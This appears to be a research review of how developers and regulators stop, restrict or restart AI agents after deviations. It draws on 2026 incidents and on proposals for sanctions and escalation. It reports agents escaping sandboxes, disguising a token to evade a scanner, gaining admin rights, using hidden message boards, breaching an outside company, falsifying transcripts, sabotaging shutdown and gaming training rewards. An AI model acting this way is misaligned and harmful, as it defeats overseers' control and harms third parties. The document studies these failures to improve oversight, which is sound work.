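In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) built graduated sanctions into a simulation of 100 agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Some agents voted honestly on proposed entries, while others approved everything, copied respected voters, malfunctioned or tried to manipulate the result. Repeated violations were supposed to lead to warnings, then rate limits, then suspension and finally a ban. Johnson ran 30 simulations with a moderate share of troublesome agents and 30 with a high share, each lasting 500 rounds.

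No agent accumulated enough violations in any run to receive even the first sanction, and turning the sanctions off changed none of the results. Johnson suggests that the system may have limited bad agents' influence by giving their votes less weight, or that the thresholds may have been too lenient. Yet the paper also reports that 3.3% of honest or malfunctioning agents in the moderate case, and 6.8% in the high case, wrongly received a serious sanction, and it gives the same percentages for the runs with sanctions turned off. These figures contradict the statement that no sanctions occurred, so an overseer shouldn't use them to estimate false alarms.

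Reducing the influence of unreliable agents helped. When votes counted equally regardless of an agent's record, the share of accepted entries that were good fell from 82.6% to 79.4% in the moderate case and from 80.7% to 73.8% in the high case. Hiding every agent's votes until voting closed helped more than responding to past conduct, because it stopped agents from copying one another. Without that rule, the share fell by more than eight percentage points in both cases.

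The simulated agents followed fixed behavioural rules, so the experiment could not have shown whether language models respond to the threat of sanctions. Johnson points out that many AI agents don't remember earlier interactions and may not know that anyone has sanctioned them. Warning such agents achieves nothing unless the system also limits what they can do.

### Comparing the three responses

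None of these experiments compares shutdown, restriction and continuation after an AI agent has deviated. Biyani and colleagues sent stop requests to agents doing ordinary work, and the volunteers at Harvard could punish a partner but not restrict or dismiss one. Real incidents are a poor substitute because a developer sees only the result of the response it chose. Developers probably also respond most harshly to the agents they consider most dangerous, so a simple comparison of outcomes could make harsh responses look ineffective.

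Researchers could avoid this problem by copying the agent. They could replay a recorded run up to the moment just after a deviation, then let one copy continue with full permissions, restrict a second and ask a third to stop. The first two copies would show how often the agent deviates again, and the third would show whether it stops.

Biyani and colleagues' method could also supply the deviations, since an agent that ignores a valid stop request has broken a rule. Their Terminal-Bench tests produced about 750 such cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between later deviation rates of 10% and 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 430 independent cases for each response being compared. The 750 cases are not independent because they came from only 50 tasks, so the researchers would need a wider range of tasks.

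This would still measure only what agents do after the overseer has responded. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to tell each group of agents to expect a different response, then compare how many in each group break the rules.

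## What developers did after incidents in 2026

After different incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic carried on, tightened controls, withdrew single models, and halted training for whole classes of models. Anthropic also undid part of a model's training, which is not among the overseer's options in the running example.

### A model withdrawn and then restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had to improve on a public benchmark for training small language models and post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions tell participants to submit results to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and submitted its results to GitHub.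 Earlier models had given up on that step.

In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together while the program was running. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so a misreading can't explain this case, though conflicting instructions might explain why the model wanted to post on GitHub.

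OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, but it timed out before running. An overseer could reasonably rate that action by what it would have done. OpenAI also notes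 that the model does not always repeat the same action in a replay, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

OpenAI brought the model back under what the running example calls Restrict. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The pause could not undo the GitHub submission. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record entries cite it.

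### Three responses to the Hugging Face agents

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day its investigators found evidence linking its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, the company had already passed up one chance to stop the agents and had once repaired the system they were abusing.

Many of the agents had no internet access but could fetch software through a package server called Artifactory. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on the server, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, obtained administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server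 as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.

The agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July. Responders then discovered that the agents had gained administrator rights and created an account. They rebuilt the server, removed the shared credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used to gain those rights. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, and they soon set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

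The repair failed because it blocked particular routes out without changing the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent, and the model kept looking for other routes. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the repair addressed a contextual factor (a vulnerable server) but not a system factor that also contributed (the model's training). The overseer in the running example would have overestimated how much Restrict reduced the loss.

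Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The 27 June advice may have looked better to the people on call than it does now. But people at OpenAI had seen the message board in late May and again on 27 June, and the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it or understand its significance. Our model treats the overseer as a single decision-maker with a single value of p, whereas at OpenAI different people held different parts of the evidence and nobody put them together in time.

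OpenAI then needed several days to stop the agents. On 20 July, responders halted ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas the agents used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving that family of models had stopped. On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. It found one more version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July. In the running example, by contrast, Stop takes effect immediately.

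On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found signing keys and forgery code that the first agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator rights. Shutting down only the agents responsible for the first breach would not have removed the danger.

### The August pause

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

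OpenAI acted partly because of the breach and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level OpenAI's safety policy calls "Critical". Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made the work more urgent.

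A developer may have good reason to pause a model that has not deviated. A more capable model can do more damage, so the overseer should leave Continue at a lower value of p. The August pause is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI responds to deviations alone.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting in place new safety and security requirements, including stronger isolation, tighter network controls and closer monitoring. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

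OpenAI also tested whether Astra was less likely than its predecessor to attack outside systems. It added tempting targets to the security infrastructure surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack, went after those targets in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra never went after them.

This is more direct evidence about p than a secure sandbox can provide, but its strength depends on the number of tests. An overseer needs 23 independent tests without a deviation to be 95% confident that p is below 0.125, and 239 to be equally confident that p is below 0.0125, the threshold that applies when the damage lasts. Both figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere.

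OpenAI also made pausing the default response to serious security alarms. If a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the activity had continued because responders did not think a stop was necessary.

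The running example supports this rule for alarms about lasting damage that restricting the agent would not prevent. In that case, the threshold for stopping was 0.024, so the overseer should pause even if 97% of such alarms are false.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. It claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitoring better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records. Success on the July attack therefore doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar one.

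### The September pause and the return to training

The August requirements did not prevent another breach. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

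OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also barred internet access during training, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

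OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. Routes that are difficult to use or easy to detect could still exist. An overseer may reasonably accept such routes if it can stop an agent before it does serious harm. In July, the agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server a little over three and a half days after regaining internet access, so a 30-minute response would have been fast enough if someone had noticed them.

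The September restart condition was more demanding than the one in July. In July, OpenAI resumed testing after repairing the routes that agents had already used. In September, it also searched for routes that they had not yet used. Both conditions concern what agents can reach, so meeting them does not show whether the research model would try again.

### Anthropic's pauses and its earlier rollback

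OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because of a configuration error in an outside evaluator's test environment. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during another test. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

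According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It resumed the internal tests after introducing a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes.

Outside evaluators must now normally use sandboxes with no internet access, and before the test begins they should ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision. They must check that each task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to succeed. They must also tell the model what it may not do, for example "You should not access the internet." They may not claim that there is no internet access, since that may turn out to be false.

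This last condition reflects what went wrong. Claude had been told, falsely, that it had no internet access, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic thinks this contributed to the models' behaviour, but it also faults the models themselves. It says that they may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to solve a narrow task. The company was still investigating how much the models understood.

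For several weeks, Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and software in which its unreleased models train. It added a monitor similar to the one for tests, modified so that training would not reward models for evading it. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated monitor.

In February, before these incidents, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because of a different problem. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" even when no one had mentioned a reviewer. It had also started adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic restored a version from before the model learned these habits and changed the training environments so that the model would not learn them again.

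An overseer that controls training can lose much less by rolling a model back than by stopping it permanently, because three days of work is a small loss compared with an entire model. But a rollback requires a version saved before the problem began and a way to tell when that was. The overseer also has to change what caused the problem, or the model may learn the same behaviour again.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could obtain by cheating, and returned them to use only after repairing them. But some flawed environments stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. On 27 June, OpenAI staff similarly let a test continue despite a valid alert. Public accounts of incidents are more likely to include missed warnings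 than unnecessary stops, so these cases do not show which error is more common.

To test whether such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available Claude models behaved as badly. The experiment supports repairing training environments as well as sandboxes, because it shows that training can make this behaviour more likely. It does not show how much of the behaviour in the real incidents came from such training.

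### The responses compared

The table covers the stops but leaves out the decision of 27 June, when OpenAI's staff let the test continue.

| Case | Trigger | What the company stopped | Duration | Restart condition | Who decided | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: long-horizon model | Model bypassed its sandbox and a scanner | Internal access to one model | Not stated; ended several weeks before 20 July | Replays of past failures with new safeguards | OpenAI | 20 July |
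| OpenAI: package server | Agents gained administrator rights | The server and cybersecurity tests | Until 7 July | Rebuilt server with known routes blocked | Incident responders | By 26 August |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | Agents attacked an outside company | One test, then a family of models | Open-ended | Separate review of each workload | Responders, reporting to executives | 21 July, one day after OpenAI found the link |
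| OpenAI: August pause | The breach and Astra's hacking ability | Training of models meant for release | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | OpenAI | 18 August |
| OpenAI: September pause | Research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Escape tests, repairs and no internet access in training | OpenAI | Pause in September; restart on 23 October |
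| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests | Models entered real systems | Outside tests of unreleased models; internal tests briefly | Not stated; ended by 31 August | Better isolation, clear limits and live monitoring | Anthropic | Incidents on 30 July; new measures on 31 August |
| Anthropic: training | The same incidents | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | New monitor, with manual review for some | Anthropic | 31 August |

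These stops were temporary, except the one affecting the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack. The companies mostly stopped a type of activity, such as cybersecurity testing or reinforcement learning, rather than a particular agent. That makes sense when many agents share training and infrastructure. On 19 July, for example, a different model exploited what earlier agents had left behind.

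Most of the restart conditions concern containment and monitoring. They reduce the loss from a deviation, or the time before someone notices it, but do much less to show that p has fallen. OpenAI and Anthropic also worked on their models' behaviour, and Astra's results suggest that this can help. Developers may have emphasised containment because it is easier to verify that a network route is closed than that a model's disposition has changed.

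The companies rarely say which person or committee made the decision. For the broader pauses, they write only that "we" paused or resumed. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return after a misalignment incident. It is also developing a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond promptly.

Both companies had considerable freedom over when to pause. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily. A developer that decides case by case can take account of new evidence, but it can also give in to the temptation,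 seen in the running example, to resume because the work is worth more than stopping.

### How far outsiders can check the accounts

Which incidents became public depended on who was looking for them. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before an alert from OpenAI's monitoring tool led OpenAI to the agents. Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' earlier activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times. Meta has disclosed that a model accessed a real organisation during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A rise in reported incidents could therefore mean that agents are deviating more often, that developers are searching harder, or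 both.

The most detailed independent evidence is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, mostly from 7 to 13 July. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

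METR's findings make it hard to classify the attack as either deliberate rule-breaking or the result of a faulty test. Agents usually began looking for ways to cheat after receiving tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Better tasks might have prevented much of the activity, but METR also found that some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway.

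The agents also developed a way to make one command look like another, because they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts. METR found small-scale falsification of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An overseer could therefore be wrong to treat an agent's logs as a complete record of what it did, even if the agent never intended to deceive the overseer.

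METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, so it offers no independent check on whether the response worked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably address the causes. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

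Each developer changed several things at once and kept no comparable group of agents under the old conditions, so it would be hard to tell which measures worked, even with a full investigation. If OpenAI's long-horizon model now behaves better, the cause could be its new training, the monitor or the users' greater ability to intervene. The absence of serious incidents after a restart is also weak evidence of improvement if the monitoring is likely to miss them.

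On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one vulnerability to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

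## Proposed rules for escalation, shutdown and restart

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided how to respond to the 2026 incidents after they had happened. Several researchers have proposed rules that would set the response in advance. Some are for governments facing an AI system that nobody controls, and others are for companies and marketplaces dealing with a single misbehaving agent.

### Matching the response to the incident

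*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) presents a plan for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. It sorts these incidents by severity and by whether an AI system is working against the people trying to stop it.

In an accidental incident, no system is resisting the responders. For example, trading agents might react to one another faster than people can intervene. Disconnecting the agents ends the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that operators install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast. In an adversarial incident, the system adapts to what the responders do, so they escalate deliberately, with approval from a higher level for each step, and keep every measure in place until they have verified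 that the threat is gone.

| Class | Scale of the response | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Major restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up of national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power |
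| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

A developer can handle Class 0 without outside help. Class 2 requires the highest level of political approval and extremely high confidence that the threat is real, because the shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic triggers at this level, since a false alarm would be catastrophic.

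Suppose a freight company runs several hundred agents in one data centre to book lorries. One night they get into a bidding war with a rival's agents, and prices multiply within minutes. An automatic spending limit cuts off the company's payments without anyone's approval. This is a Class 0 response to what looks like an accident. If a rush of genuine orders caused the price rise instead, the company loses one night's bookings.

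The next morning, the logs show that one agent opened an account with a cloud provider after the cut-off and copied itself there. The incident now looks adversarial, so the company isolates the copy rather than simply resetting the payment system. By evening, staff have found more copies in two of the provider's regions. Shutting down both regions would be a Class 1 measure, which a government authority would have to approve. If the alarm turned out to be false, the shutdown would have needlessly disrupted thousands of customers with no connection to the agents. A Class 2 measure would be disproportionate unless the copies threatened far worse harm than disruption to the freight market.

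Once the responders have contained the copies, Gruetzemacher wants them to remove the threat completely before they lift any restrictions. Otherwise a single surviving copy could force them to start containment again.

Gruetzemacher leaves out detection, and acknowledges that he doesn't explain how responders would tell an accident from an attack. The freight company needed a night to tell which it had, and the Hugging Face attack remained hard to classify even after METR's investigation. Responders can reduce the problem by using the automatic cut-off first, since it requires no diagnosis, and then working out the cause before they decide how to restart.

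His threshold for escalating also needs adjusting, so that responders compare the damage their measures would cause with the further harm they expect to prevent. He suggests using a class of measures when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measures would cause, but no measure can undo harm that has already happened. Suppose shutting down the two cloud regions would cause 10 units of damage and, if the alarm is true, prevent 100. The authority should act once the chance of a true alarm exceeds 10%, even if the copies have done no damage yet.

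Gruetzemacher hopes the threat of these measures will deter advanced AI systems from trying to take control. He accepts that the threat may not be credible, because leaders will hesitate to cut off their own country's power. This is the overseer's commitment problem on a national scale. He therefore proposes making society better able to withstand a shutdown, for example with emergency food supplies, so that carrying out the threat would do less harm.

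### Who can order a stop

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), law professor Perez objects to the idea of a "kill switch" because it makes stopping an AI system look like a purely technical problem. A switch is useless if nobody has the authority to press it or knows when to. Perez asks what can be halted, who may order it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts.

People may fail to use even a simple stop control. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station in Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Anyone there could have pressed the stop button, but people walked past for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee pressed it. The man died ten days later.

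The authority to stop an AI system is also often unclear. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that the bypass was narrow and already known. The government used export-control powers and disclosed no specific national-security finding. If the order was a mistake, it harmed Anthropic and all its customers.

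Perez's most useful point for overseers is that they can stop a model without its consent. When a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, which a separate program with access to the email account carries out. Whoever controls that program can revoke its passwords, close the account or cut the connection, and this works whatever the model produces.

Relying on the model to follow shutdown instructions is risky because it may resist legitimate ones or obey an impostor's. Perez cites Schlatter and colleagues' tests of 13 models, in which some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's. In another case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed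 his display name to match the owner's.

Control of permissions has to include any that the agent has acquired for itself, such as the administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created.

Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Where a stop had been possible in principle, people mostly lacked the legal authority in cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased risk scores, and the technical means in cases of physical harm and autonomous systems. The 80% figure probably overstates how often stopping fails, because a system that someone stops before it does harm is unlikely to enter a database of harmful incidents.

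### What the law allows after an incident

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. Organisations that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. These duties have not yet taken effect. The Act also provides for national market surveillance authorities to investigate a risky system and require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it.

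Perez criticises the Act for not specifying who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may run again. The powers of correction and recall partly settle who may act, but they suit a defective product better than an agent that is doing damage now. The duty to suspend can work faster, but it has a low threshold, and the organisation that suspends the system bears the losses if the suspicion is wrong.

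In the United States, according to Perez, no AI-specific law gives an authority the power to halt a running system. State AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose, so they let a state demand information after an incident but not order a shutdown. States can also sue under more general laws. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California filed a case against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about the models' safety. A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it is too slow to stop an agent mid-attack.

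Perez reviewed 40 laws, policies and company frameworks on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when to resume. He proposes a legal duty to maintain the means of stopping an agent at every point where someone could halt it. Governments would gain emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on, and regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. Since any stop may fail, he also wants backup channels and plans to repair the damage.

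### Graduated sanctions for agents

Sanctioning a single agent is less disruptive than stopping a whole system. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid adapt the penalties that governments use against cartels. A platform could lower the trust score of an agent caught colluding, making it less likely to be chosen for valuable work. It could also remove the agent's access to tools, shared memory or communication with other agents, confine it to low-value transactions under closer scrutiny, exclude it for a fixed time, or ban it permanently.

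*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes five levels of response for military AI agents, based on a score for how well people are still controlling them. If the score falls below 0.4, a separate system removes some of the agent's tools. The paper requires a separate system because an agent could reason its way around an instruction not to use the tools.

Sanctioned agents also need a way to return to good standing. *Institutional AI* (2026) starts with the simplest scheme, in which an agent is suspended for a fixed period after one violation and then returns to normal. This may make cautious agents too timid, while aggressive ones may accept occasional suspensions and keep breaking the rules. A more elaborate scheme adds warnings and fines. Agents return to good standing through a voluntary compliance programme after a warning, by earning credits for good behaviour after a fine, or through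 a formal procedure after a suspension.

A second paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), applies such a scheme to AI-run firms in a market. Warnings carry no penalty, fines rise with repeated violations, and a suspended firm produces nothing for a set time, such as five rounds. A program applies the published rules and records every step in a log that nobody can alter. Automatic enforcement makes the threat of punishment more credible than if a manager had to decide, but the program will also punish firms for false alarms.

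Warnings that carry no penalty can leave the overseer much worse off. In the running example, an agent that only gets a warning for its first deviation gains 3 and loses nothing. Suppose ten clean periods erase the warning, and the penalty for a second deviation before then is severe enough to deter it. The agent can then deviate every eleventh period without being punished. At δ = 0.9, the agent gets 14.4 this way, compared with 10 for always complying, and the overseer gets 5.4 instead of 20. If the warning never expired, the agent would deviate only once and the overseer would get 10.

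Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, gives another example of how a gentle start can fail. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in years of jail. If the other player cooperates, cooperating means one year and defecting means none. Each defection also carries a penalty proportional to the number of earlier defections. If the penalty grows by 0.4 years each time, the first three defections add 0, 0.4 and 0.8 years, so defecting is better than cooperating until the fourth defection, which adds 1.2 years.

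In Harré's game, the accumulated penalty applies only when a player defects again, so a player who defects three times and then stops saves 1.8 years in total, as long as the other player keeps cooperating. This weakens Harré's expectation that forward-looking agents will avoid even lightly punished violations because the penalties accumulate. Harré also suggests letting old violations fade from the record so that early mistakes don't count forever, but this would let the player start defecting again. The earlier two-step rule avoids both problems by restricting the agent permanently after its first deviation, though this is hard on agents that deviate by accident.

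Sanctions also require someone to identify the offender. Idowu and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to tell whether agents colluded intentionally or by accident. A developer could also change 1% of a banned model's parameters and release it under a new name with a clean record. Blycha and colleagues propose registering every agent and linking it to an identified person or company, which would make such evasion harder. They list testing their system in practice as an open question.

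### Penalties for agents without motives

Kolt doubts that penalties designed for people can work on AI agents. Fines and prison deter people who value money and freedom, but AI agents value neither by default. Developers could try to build in such motives, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Penalties also can't fix the many failures that come from a lack of competence.

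This objection is strong against punishing agents to deter them, but much weaker against taking away their tools. In the running example, restricting the agent means a deviation causes a loss of 1 instead of 8, whatever the agent wants. Johnson points out that limiting how often an agent can act slows harmful behaviour even if the agent remembers nothing between tasks. The people running the agent can also learn from a sanction that they need to intervene, and they do have motives that the law can influence.

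Penalties can also work during training, by changing what the agent learns. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without any agreement. When the researchers added a penalty for above-average prices to the learning process, collusion fell sharply and approached zero as the penalty grew. These simulations don't show that an agent that has finished training would respond to the announcement of a fine.

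### Commitments by companies

The law gives authorities few powers to order developers to stop using a model, so much depends on what developers promise. One proposal is that AI companies commit in advance to stop using any model they catch seriously subverting their control. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has suggested that, at a minimum, the company should disclose the incident, stop using comparably capable models, and obtain an independent review before redeploying them. If an AI system has interests of its own, it may also be morally wrong to keep making it work after it has tried to escape.

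Halting comparable models makes sense if they share the training that caused the problem or can exploit what the offending agents left behind, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. But a wider halt makes a false alarm more expensive, and the company bears most of that cost. It therefore has a reason to decide that an incident was not "serious", or to search less carefully for incidents.

A company can also withdraw its promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. A commitment would be more credible if it defined the finding that triggers a halt precisely enough for an outsider to check, and if someone other than the company's management decided whether the finding had occurred. The moral objection doesn't depend on deterring anyone. If that objection is right, the company should stop even when restrictions would make the model safe.

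### What to require before a restart

Most of these proposals give more detail on stopping an agent than on restarting it. The restart conditions they include provide very different kinds of evidence.

| Source of the condition | What must happen before a restart | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher | Verified removal of the threat, then a "safe mode" for diagnostics | How to verify that the threat is gone |
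| *Institutional AI* | A fixed time, credits for good behaviour or a formal procedure | Whether the agent behaves well only while restricted |
| Return of Fable 5 in June and July 2026 | A new filter that blocks the demonstrated bypass | Whether other bypasses exist |
| OpenAI's September 2026 restart | A search for escape routes, followed by repairs | Whether the model would try to escape again |
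| Shlegeris's policy | Independent review | How much the reviewers can see |

A fixed suspension is the weakest condition. It may deter an agent that responds to penalties, but an agent that does nothing for five rounds provides no evidence about what it will do in the sixth. Five clean rounds under restriction are only slightly better. They let the overseer say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.45, but Continue is the best choice only when p is below 0.125. Showing that p is below 0.125 with the same confidence takes 23 clean rounds, as calculated earlier.

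A long probation also lowers the overseer's payoff if the agent was innocent. At δ = 0.9, keeping a compliant agent under Restrict for 23 periods lowers the payoff by about 9.1, nearly half of the 20 the overseer would get from Continue. The overseer can lose much less by running many tests at once before the restart, provided the agent can't tell them from real work.

For a model that could do serious harm, a developer can present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. After a breach, the developer should use the safety case to explain what caused it, what has changed, and why the change would prevent another breach or keep the harm small. OpenAI's escape tests in September covered only what its agents could reach, so a safety case based on them would justify a return to Restrict more easily than a return to Continue.

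A safety case can also list the findings that would prove it wrong, such as another attempt to reach the internet, and commit the developer to stopping again if any of them occurs. Reviewers need access to the logs and tests as well as the argument. Otherwise they can check whether the developer's conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is complete.
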